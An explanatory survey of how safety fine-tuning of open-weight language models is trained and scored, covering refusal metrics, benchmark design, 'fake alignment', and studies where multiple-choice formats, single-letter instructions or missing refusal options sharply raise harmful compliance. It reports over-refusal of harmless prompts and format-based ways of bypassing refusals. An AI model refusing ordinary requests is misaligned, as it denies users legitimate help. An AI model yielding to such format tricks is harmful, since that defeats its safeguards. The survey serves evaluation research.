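# Testing the safety fine-tuning of open-weight language models: real gains and evaluation artefacts

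## How safety fine-tuning works and how its results are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, and builds its output one token at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of the behaviour they want. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this second stage meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, such as fraud or weapons-making, while it still helps with everything else. Developers usually report the share of harmful test prompts that the model declined, or the share on which it gave harmful help, before and after training. This score can improve without any gain in judgement, because a model that has lost the ability to give useful answers can't give harmful help.

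### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and train further. The weights determine how the model generates its outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). A company that keeps its weights private can also screen prompts and answers with separate programs, and it can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. When a model is downloaded, the user decides which other software runs beside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such outside filters "trivial" for that user to disable.

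Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers also have no central point from which to observe how people use or adapt an open-weight model after release.

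That leaves only the behaviour that training has put into the weights, and even this is not permanent. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. But before asking whether a safeguard survives deliberate removal, one needs to know whether the model had the claimed behaviour at release.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a file of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$ and the response $y$ that the developer wants. The training software splits both into tokens and works out, for each token of the response, what probability the current model gives it after the prompt and the earlier response tokens. The loss is the quantity that training drives down. For a single pair it is

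$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log P_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $n$ for the number of tokens in the response and $P_\theta$ for the model's probability. Standard SFT minimises the average of this quantity over the training data, as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) sets out. A response token that the model already expects with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss. One that it expects with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of examples the software moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. The sum runs over the response tokens alone, so the prompt serves only as context. This is the default for prompt-and-response data in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual of an open-source training tool.

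In safety training, the target response is usually either a refusal or an answer in a constrained format. A refusal answers a harmful request with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this", an example from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). A constrained format requires a particular form of output, such as one letter, yes or no, or a set of fixed fields. For instance, a harmless question in ARC, a collection of school science questions, asks which form of energy turned into sound when a baby shook a rattle. It gives four options, and the whole target response is the letter C, for mechanical energy. A safety question in the same style might describe a customer who wants to get a wine stain out of a coat and ask whether an assistant should help, with "yes" as the target.

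These targets differ greatly in length. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ARC and several other harmless data sets. Their targets averaged one token for ARC, 4.4 for BoolQ (a set of yes/no reading questions) and 676 for Alpaca (a general collection of instructions). An average Alpaca example therefore adds hundreds of terms to the sum in the formula, compared with one for ARC.

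The formula also shows that SFT on refusals alone does not require a model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose that every training prompt is harmful and every response is the same refusal. The loss is zero for any model that gives that refusal with certainty after each training prompt, even if it also refuses every harmless prompt. Adding harmless prompts with ordinary answers to the training data prevents this, because a model that always refuses has a very large loss on those pairs. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, for instance, mixed their refusals into 20,000 general instructions.

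A model can also lower its training loss on constrained formats, such as multiple choice, without learning anything about the questions. For example, a model that was about to begin a full sentence might give the correct letter a probability of only 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it learns only that the output must be one of four letters, each equally likely, its loss falls to $\log 4$, about 1.4. This doesn't prove that real training takes this shortcut, since developers start from a model that can already tell many kinds of request apart, and it may keep that ability. But a low training loss alone can't show whether the model took the shortcut.

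Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two small matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k)$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W_0$ and a rank $r$ of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Subtracting $BA$ after training restores the original, so testers can run the same model with and without the safety update.

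A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. With LoRA, the copy only needs to contain the small matrices, so researchers can keep many checkpoints. Hu and colleagues cut the size of a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes this way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on five data sets with four LoRA settings, making five passes through the data each time, which gives 400 checkpoints if one is saved per pass. A published safety score usually comes from one checkpoint in such a collection, so a reader needs to know how the developer picked it.

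### From a prompt to a score

A safety test has five steps: choose prompts, wrap them in the chat template, generate a response to each, judge the responses, and average the resulting labels. Choices made at each step can change the final score even when the model's weights stay the same.

A score applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Xie and colleagues point out that all the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, are commands. A high refusal rate on AdvBench therefore doesn't show whether the model would refuse the same requests phrased as questions.

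A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. The chat template inserts those markers, which vary even between models built from the same base. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, the wrong markers make performance "drastically worse", and without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. A test with that error can collect responses that contain no refusal and perhaps no help either.

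The chat template and the system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can greatly affect the result of a safety test. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for wordings that overcome the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024. The search succeeded in 77% of cases with the template that Meta recommends, 85% with the default template of Hugging Face's software library, and 47% when the researchers left out the system message. Anyone who used one of these set-ups to test a model before fine-tuning and another to test it afterwards could report a large change in safety that the training had not caused.

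The tester then generates responses, using either greedy decoding or sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same text each time. Sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, so the text varies. Beyer and colleagues object that most robustness research uses greedy decoding, although deployed chatbots mostly sample. A model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding may still give harmful help in some sampled responses.

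A judge then labels each response. The judge can be a simple rule that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry", a trained classifier, or another language model with instructions. The judge's categories matter as much as its accuracy. Xie and colleagues label a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the unsafe request, and as refusal otherwise, even if it contains no refusing sentence. By their definition, a response consisting of a stray letter is a refusal. A judge with a further category for responses that neither refuse nor answer would label it unusable output. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran two judges, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, because researchers disagree over whether a safe response has to be a refusal.

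### The question sets

Five sets of prompts or questions come up again and again in this field:

- AdvBench contains 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026).
- SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 categories.
- BeaverTails contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safe or unsafe labels, across 14 categories of harm, as *BeaverTails* (2023) describes it.
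- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts.
- WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, and stands in for a direct measure of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security.

Unlike the other benchmarks, WMDP measures a model's knowledge rather than its refusals. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. This assumes that the model's answers reflect its knowledge. With four options per question, a model that always chose the same letter would score around 25% if the correct answers were evenly spread across the letters, regardless of its knowledge.

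BeaverTails is too large for most tests, so researchers use different subsets of it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives to refusal, used 625 unsafe examples randomly chosen from the test split. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the 700 prompts of a separate evaluation split, plus 500 that they had selected as clearly harmful with the help of GPT-4o. Two scores reported "on BeaverTails" may therefore be based on largely different prompts.

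Of the five, only XSTest is designed to pair harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes. For example, it pairs a safe question about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about killing a person. Harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in wording, topic or format are called matched benign prompts. Several of the rates below cannot be computed without them.

### The rates, and the model that refuses everything

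The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the model gives the harmful help; many papers call it the attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, and it needs a statement of which prompts. Refusing harmless requests is over-refusal. The refusal gap combines the two sides:

$$G = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{benign}}$$

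where $R_{\text{harmful}}$ is the refusal rate on harmful prompts and $R_{\text{benign}}$ the refusal rate on matched benign prompts.

A model that answers every prompt with the same apology would get a perfect score on AdvBench or SORRY-Bench, which contain only harmful prompts. On XSTest, it would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts, for a harmful-compliance rate of zero, but it would also refuse all 250 safe ones. Its refusal gap, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe prompts, would be 100 − 100 = 0. Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". They added the unsafe prompts to catch the opposite case, a model that helps with everything, which would do perfectly on the safe prompts but also have a refusal gap of zero.

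The table works through these cases and three others, for a judge that labels unusable output separately. All five models are hypothetical.

| Model's behaviour | Harmful-compliance rate | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | Refusal rate, benign prompts | Refusal gap (points) | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Helps with everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
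| Returns one letter to everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses harmful prompts, returns one letter to benign ones | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| Refuses harmful prompts, answers benign ones | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100% |

Four of the five models have a harmful-compliance rate of zero, but only one of those four is useful. Testers can identify the first and third models as failures from the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. They cannot identify the fourth this way, because it tells the prompts apart but still cannot answer a harmless question, so they also have to count usable answers. Very different models can also have the same gap. A model that refuses 60% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones has a gap of 50 points, as does one that refuses 95% and 45%, though few people would want to use the latter. A report should therefore give both rates alongside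 the gap.

Real models fall between these extremes. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, with its original system message, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. If partial refusals count as refusals, the gap between its refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts could be at most about 40 points, even if it refused every unsafe prompt. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and fully or partly refused 8.4% of the safe ones, a gap of about 91 points.

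Many careful studies don't collect the data needed to compare how often a model refuses harmful and harmless prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled 1,840 safety prompts from four sources, all of them harmful or unsafe, and used only the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest. They also checked accuracy on the fine-tuning task and the coherence of responses, which would reveal whether a model had stopped producing sensible text. But a fluent model that had begun to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects could pass both checks.

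### What counts as a real change

A safety gain from fine-tuning is real if the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than it did before, does so on new prompts and in the formats in which it will be used, and can still answer requests. An apparent gain is a higher safety score produced by the test design without the behavioural change the score is supposed to show.

The comparison with the earlier model is essential because a large gap may have existed before training. The comparison measures the change in the gap, $G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}$, with the template, decoding method and judge held constant. New prompts are necessary because a model can memorise its training examples or react to phrasing they share. The trained format is the prompt and answer format of the fine-tuning data, and any other format is untrained. A model that has learned to answer "no"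 to yes/no questions about harmful requests may or may not decline when someone makes the request directly.

How many formats a test must cover depends on how the model will be used. If a company uses a model only to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, with yes-or-no answers, it may only need the model to succeed in that format. An open-weight release is harder to vouch for, because the developer does not know which formats downstream users will choose. Developers also partly decide what counts as harmful. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some jurisdictions, and they argue for testing on content that most or all developers consider harmful. A model that answers one of the disputed questions may be doing what its developer intended.

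## Tests that ask the same question in two formats

A tester can check whether a safety score depends on the answer format by asking a model the same question twice, once as an open question and once with a list of options. If the model recognises harmful requests in general, the two results should roughly agree. They often differ by tens of percentage points, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the test.

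### "Fake alignment" in the models of 2023

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested 14 chat models in both formats. They wrote safety questions on fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. The open version was the question alone. The multiple-choice version added two answers, a safe one from a well-behaved model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and an unsafe one from a model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. In all five published examples, the safe answer is a refusal. GPT-4 judged the open answers and agreed with human judges on about 92% of a sample.

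A model might fail the multiple-choice version simply because it is bad at multiple choice. As a control, Wang and colleagues ran 100 ARC science questions in both formats. The models averaged 76.2% correct on multiple choice and 81.5% on open questions. (The 14 results they list actually average 75.4% and 80.6%, but the gap is the same.) On the safety questions the gap was far wider, with an average of about 51% in multiple choice and 95% in open answers. Individual models varied a great deal:

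| Model | ARC, multiple choice | ARC, open | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 95% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Qwen-14B | 86% | 88% | 69.3% | 98.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 61% | 85% | 25.3% | 89.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 65% | 82% | 20.0% | 97.3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 71% | 66% | 17.3% | 85.3% |
| MOSS-SFT | 52% | 58% | 10.7% | 94.7% |

Judged on open questions alone, Baichuan2-7B looks almost as safe as GPT-3.5-Turbo. In multiple choice it passed one question in five.

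Wang and colleagues explain the gap by mismatched generalisation, an idea they take from earlier work on how people get around safety training. In pre-training a model picks up a wide range of abilities, including how to answer multiple-choice questions. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs. The model may therefore learn what a safe answer to an open question sounds like without learning which content is harmful. They call the result fake alignment, and they propose two scores to measure it. Let $S_{O,i}$ be 1 if the model's open answer to question $i$ is safe and 0 otherwise, and let $S_{M,i}$ be 1 if it picks the safe option and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ questions, the Consistency Score (CS) and the Consistent Safety Score (CSS) are

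$$CS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S_{O,i}=S_{M,i}], \qquad CSS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{O,i}\,S_{M,i}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. CS is the share of questions with the same verdict in both formats, so a model that failed everything would have a perfect CS. CSS is the share that the model passed in both formats, and it can't exceed the lower of the two separate scores. For Baichuan2-7B it has to lie between 17% and 20%. When open answers are nearly all safe, CSS is little more than the multiple-choice score under another name, and it inherits any flaw in the multiple-choice test.

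### Other explanations for the gap

Wang and colleagues' published percentages move in steps of 1.33 points overall and 6.67 points within a subject, which implies 75 safety questions, 15 on each subject. They showed each question more than once with the options swapped, and a model passed a question only if it chose the safe answer every time. They describe no such rule for the four-option ARC questions.

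This matters for models that favour one letter. A model that always answered A would score 0% on the safety questions but about 25% on ARC. A model that picked at random would pass 25% of the safety questions, since each is asked in two orders. Three of the models in the table scored less than that. They may have favoured one letter or preferred the unsafe answers, and the pass rates don't show which.

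The stricter rule probably doesn't account for the whole gap. If Baichuan2-7B could reliably answer some of the ARC questions and gave a fixed letter for the rest, its 65% score would mean that it could reliably answer about 53% of them. It would then also score about 53% under the stricter rule, which is still far above 20%.

The two formats also set different tasks. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers told the model to act as an impartial judge and pick the better of two answers. Comparing two finished answers and preferring the refusal to the one that sounds helpful may well be a different ability from declining a request. A model that refused to choose would also have failed, since the formula gives credit only for the correct letter.

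Wang and colleagues' prompt variations, which left the weights unchanged, suggest that the wording had a large effect on some models. When each model had to assess whether the options were safe before choosing the safer one, Baichuan2-7B rose from 20% to 47% and Vicuna-7B from 25% to 51%. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM2-6B rose from 17% to 47%. But MOSS-SFT stayed at or below about 10% in both variations, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse.

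For their most direct evidence, they fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B and MOSS-SFT on the open safety questions, using the text of the safe option as the target response, and then tested both models on the same questions in both formats. Both scored 100% on the open version. In multiple choice, ChatGLM2-6B rose from 17.33% to 29.33%, and MOSS-SFT fell from 10.67% to 6.67%.

The models had memorised the answers, so their perfect scores on the open-ended questions were only an apparent gain. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to produce a refusal and still fail to choose that same refusal from two options. Fake alignment would explain this, but so would producing and choosing being separate abilities, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

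The difference between the two formats is also smaller than it looks. ChatGLM2-6B had passed 64 of the 75 open questions before training, so it could gain at most 11. It gained 9 in multiple choice. This model improved by nearly the same amount in both formats, although Wang and colleagues call the multiple-choice changes almost negligible. MOSS-SFT gained 4 open questions and lost 3 multiple-choice ones, changes too small to support a firm conclusion.

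Training on multiple-choice questions had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues built new multiple-choice questions from a separate set of more than 900 open questions and fine-tuned five models on them. Almost all of the models then had a CSS above 80%, and ChatGLM2-6B rose by 69.33 points. But if the safe option is nearly always an apology, a model can pass by choosing whichever answer apologises. The test would need harmless requests, for which the helpful answer is correct, to expose that shortcut. Wang and colleagues' method cannot produce such questions because it always uses a toxic answer as the alternative.

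### Forced choice among harmful options

Wang and colleagues always gave the model a safe option, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed it in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and gave each one four harmful options and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models in seven formats, from the question alone to an instruction to choose an option and explain the choice, followed by two formats that requested more detail. They ran one model with and without its reasoning mode, which makes 15 settings. The table gives the average harmful-compliance rate over those settings, calculated from the counts Chen and colleagues published for each category of harm.

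| Format | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Options listed | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 23.8% | 31.4% |
| Instruction to choose | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to choose and explain | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| More detail requested | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Most detail requested | 32.6% | 46.8% |

On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek-chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a harmful-compliance rate of 0.0% in the open format. When the models were instructed to choose and explain, the rate rose to 72.3% for DeepSeek-chat-V3.2 and 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. A test that used only open questions would not have shown this difference.

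In the last two rows, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 78.0% to 6.0% in Chinese when it was prompted for more detail, but only from 70.0% to 49.7% in English. A model that couldn't recognise the harm would be unlikely to have improved in this way. It seems to have had the ability but not used it when the task looked like a quiz.

Chen and colleagues ran several controls, mostly on GPT-4o:

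- When they removed the options but still requested an explanation, GPT-4o's rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%.
- When they shuffled the options, GPT-4o chose the same content 66.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Among the questions where it complied both times, a habit of choosing one letter therefore can't be the main cause.
- When they kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones, the rate of detailed harmful answers in four models fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%. The models still usually chose an option.

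The low rate with harmless options shows that multiple choice alone doesn't make a model produce harmful material. It also shows how much of the harmful content came from the testers. A model that picks a harmless option and explains it has written nothing the judge would count as harmful, so a low rate was almost guaranteed.

One further control has a scoring problem. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its option without any explanation, and its rate of harmful compliance fell only from 31.0% to 30.0%. Yet they state that a response consisting only of an option letter does not count as harmful compliance. If the judges had applied that rule, a model that followed the instruction should have scored close to zero, unless it repeated the text of the option.

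The judges' instructions were to count any response that presented one harmful option as more effective or more likely than the others, and the human annotators who checked the judges counted any selection at all. The 30.0% therefore probably includes responses that chose an option without explaining the choice, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that requests for an explanation add little.

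The main result still holds, because Chen and colleagues also report a stricter rate that excludes bare selections. Under the instruction to choose and explain, this rate averaged 53.4% in Chinese and 51.7% in English, up from about 5% for the question alone. Even this rate is looser than its definition, which requires executable steps or information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. The judge's instructions also accepted a logical reason for the choice, and the prompt had asked for such a reason.

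The choice of questions also mattered. GPT-5's compliance rate never exceeded 4.3% on human-written questions, but it reached 82.7% on a Chinese set that GPT-5 itself had generated. Chen and colleagues caution that the generated questions may be more ambiguous or less direct. If so, some of the extra compliance may come from questions on which developers would disagree about the right response.

### The options or the instruction

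The control without options suggests that the options cause most of the difference between the two formats. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, point instead to the instruction to answer with a letter. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, in the original multiple-choice form and as open questions. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they had refused its open form, and they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest. A multiple-choice WMDP score therefore does not indicate whether a model would refuse the same question from a user.

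Epifantsev and colleagues then varied the prompt, always keeping the options in it, for 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple choice. When the prompt contained only the question and the options, Llama's probability of beginning its reply with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals, was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered this probability to about 0.05.

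The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Across the seven formats Chen and colleagues tested, listing the options raised average harmful compliance in Chinese only from 5.0% to 9.2%. Most of the overall rise came when the prompt presented the item as multiple choice and told the model to choose. The model can't follow that instruction without options, so removing either the options or the instruction should lower the rate. The studies also measured different outcomes. Epifantsev and colleagues looked only at the most probable first token, and no judge assessed whether answering a WMDP question with a letter amounted to harmful help. A model that gave a letter and then declined to say more would have counted as answering.

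They also looked for a cause inside the network by switching off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that pushed Llama most strongly towards a letter. The probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but most of the refusal did not come back in Llama, and none did in Qwen3-8B.

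### How much a format gap can show

Format gaps also appear in tests unrelated to refusing harmful requests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models from early 2026 on 220 matched questions. Open answers scored 4.8 points higher than multiple choice on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They scored 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, multiple choice scored 9.2 points higher. Open answers had scored higher on the ARC questions in the 2023 study, so the direction of the gap varies even among capability controls.

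The size of the gap also depended on the model. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% in multiple choice and 75.0% in open answers, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0%. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option, but used a language model to judge open answers. He warns that the gap therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the scoring. The same caution applies to the results of Wang and colleagues and of Epifantsev and colleagues.

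A gap between the two scores shows that neither can substitute for the other. It doesn't show which score reflects the model's true level of safety, or that the model doesn't understand harm. Multiple choice still has some value, since Gringras cites earlier work on the SafetyBench question set that found a correlation between multiple-choice safety scores and safety in open answers.

For a fine-tuned model, it is more useful to measure how much the score in each format changed from the original model to the trained one. If the score rises only in the trained format, the training has probably taught something specific to that format. If it rises in both, the tester still needs matched benign prompts to check that the model doesn't refuse everything.

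### When the missing refusal option is the cause

A model can pick one of the options it is given even when it is able to work out that all of them are wrong. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) showed this with simple addition in *Wait, that's not an option*. They told GPT-4o, then a current model, to reply only with A or B. It solved every problem when one of the options was right. When both were wrong and the prompt didn't hint at this, it never objected or gave the correct sum. GPT-4o could add, so the failure came from following the instruction. People make similar mistakes, as 50 volunteers caught an average of only two out of three such trick questions.

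Góral and colleagues also tried 50 scenarios in which every option was unsafe or plainly incorrect. GPT-4o refused 98% of them when warned that the right answer might be missing, 88% with no warning, and 68% when told to choose regardless. The scenarios were the same each time, so the 30-point spread comes entirely from the instructions in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested the missing option directly by adding a fifth choice, a refusal, to their English prompts. The harmful-compliance rates changed as follows:

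| Model | Four harmful options | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The lack of a listed refusal option explains nearly all of the failure for DeepSeek-chat-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o, but very little of it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama chose the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. A small fine-tuning pilot by Chen and colleagues removed the weakness on new questions in the same format.

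Whether the high rates in the middle column are an artefact depends on the claim they are used to support. If a company builds a model into a form that accepts only A, B, C or D, the model will face the same restriction in use, and the rate describes a real risk. If a critic cites the 96.7% as evidence of how DeepSeek-chat-V3.2 handles ordinary requests, the figure is misleading, because the restricted format causes most of the failures. The error can also favour the developer. If the refusal option were offered only in the test run after fine-tuning, that change alone would lower this model's rate by 90 points.

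A low rate with the refusal option doesn't show good judgement either. Chen and colleagues report results with that option only for harmful questions. A model that recognised the harm would choose to refuse, but so would a model that picked the refusal option whenever it was offered.

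## Training experiments that change the refusal examples

Comparing finished models can show that refusals depend on the format, but it rarely shows which part of the training caused this. Researchers can get closer to the cause by training several copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect. They have varied the number of refusals, their wording, or the harmless examples that accompany them.

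### More refusals in the training data

Bianchi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to turn the questions into instructions and to write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions, and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture with LoRA.

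When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial drop. General ability barely changed. Accuracy on BoolQ was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples also gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Neither the harmfulness scores nor BoolQ could reveal this. Benchmark software normally scores BoolQ's yes/no questions by comparing the probabilities of the two answers, so a model can do well even if it would refuse when writing freely. Bianchi and colleagues suspected the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

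The phrasing of the training prompts also mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually responded safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, though it would argue for the same claim when told to. This model would therefore have appeared safe on a test of opinion questions.

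### What the training loss leaves undecided

Both problems can arise because the training data do not specify what the model should do in some situations. Suppose that all the harmful training prompts share a surface cue, such as a sensitive word or a multiple-choice layout, and none of the harmless ones do. Let $q(h, s)$ be the probability that the model refuses a prompt, where $h$ is 1 if the prompt is harmful and $s$ is 1 if it contains the cue. If prompts differ only in these two features, the part of the loss that depends on the decision to refuse is

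$$L = -N_1 \log q(1,1) \;-\; N_0 \log\bigl(1 - q(0,0)\bigr)$$

where $N_1$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_0$ the number of harmless ones. The other two combinations do not appear in the formula:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | In the training data, with a refusal | Not in the training data |
| Harmless prompt | Not in the training data | In the training data, with an answer |

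A model that refuses every harmful prompt has a loss of zero, and so does a model that refuses every prompt with the cue. The second model will refuse harmless prompts that contain the cue and comply with harmful prompts that don't. A test that uses only harmful prompts with the cue gives both models a perfect score.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, argue that models tend to learn the cue rather than the user's intent, because networks usually learn simple features before complex ones, and a word or a chat template is simpler than intent. Once the cue alone has brought the loss close to zero, the remaining updates are too small to teach the model much about intent.

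They support this with measurements from a reinforcement learning run, in which a model earns rewards for safe responses instead of copying target responses. During the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, and so did over-refusal and the model's dependence on the chat template. Between steps 40 and 100, template dependence fell but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that sensitive words had become the main trigger for refusals. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the model learned little more. This is an interpretation of training curves, and SFT may not go through the same stages.

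### The same prompts with different refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the refusals. They trained four base models from 2024, with no prior instruction training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The safety examples came from the data of Bianchi and colleagues, where a typical response contains a refusal sentence and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim used a language model to produce versions with both parts, with only the refusal sentence, and with only the explanation.

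One prompt in the training data is about putting a fork in a microwave. The full response contains an explicit refusal to give instructions, followed by an explanation that the metal can cause sparks or a fire. The explanation-only version omits the explicit refusal and starts with the danger, but still gives no instructions.

The table compares models trained on both parts with models trained on the explanation alone. Kim and Kim report compliance rates, so the refusal gap is the compliance rate on safe prompts minus the rate on harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts, the gap is 39 − 2 = 37 points.

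| Model | Safety responses in training | Compliance, AdvBench (harmful) | Compliance, XSTest (safe) | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both parts | 2% | 39% | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explanation only | 2% | 71% | 69 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Both parts | 1% | 49% | 48 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Explanation only | 4% | 75% | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Both parts | 1% | 44% | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Explanation only | 0% | 68% | 68 |
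| Qwen2.5-7B | Both parts | 2% | 37% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanation only | 3% | 65% | 62 |

The two Llama models are indistinguishable on AdvBench alone, although one answers almost twice as many safe prompts as the other. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the explanation-only model gave instructions, while the model trained on both parts generated an apology and a refusal to help with anything that might cause harm.

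Ranking models by AdvBench alone can put them in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, complied with 7% of the AdvBench prompts, which makes it the least safe of the three Llama models by that measure. But it complied with 85% of the safe XSTest prompts, and this 78-point gap makes it the best of the three at telling the two sets of prompts apart.

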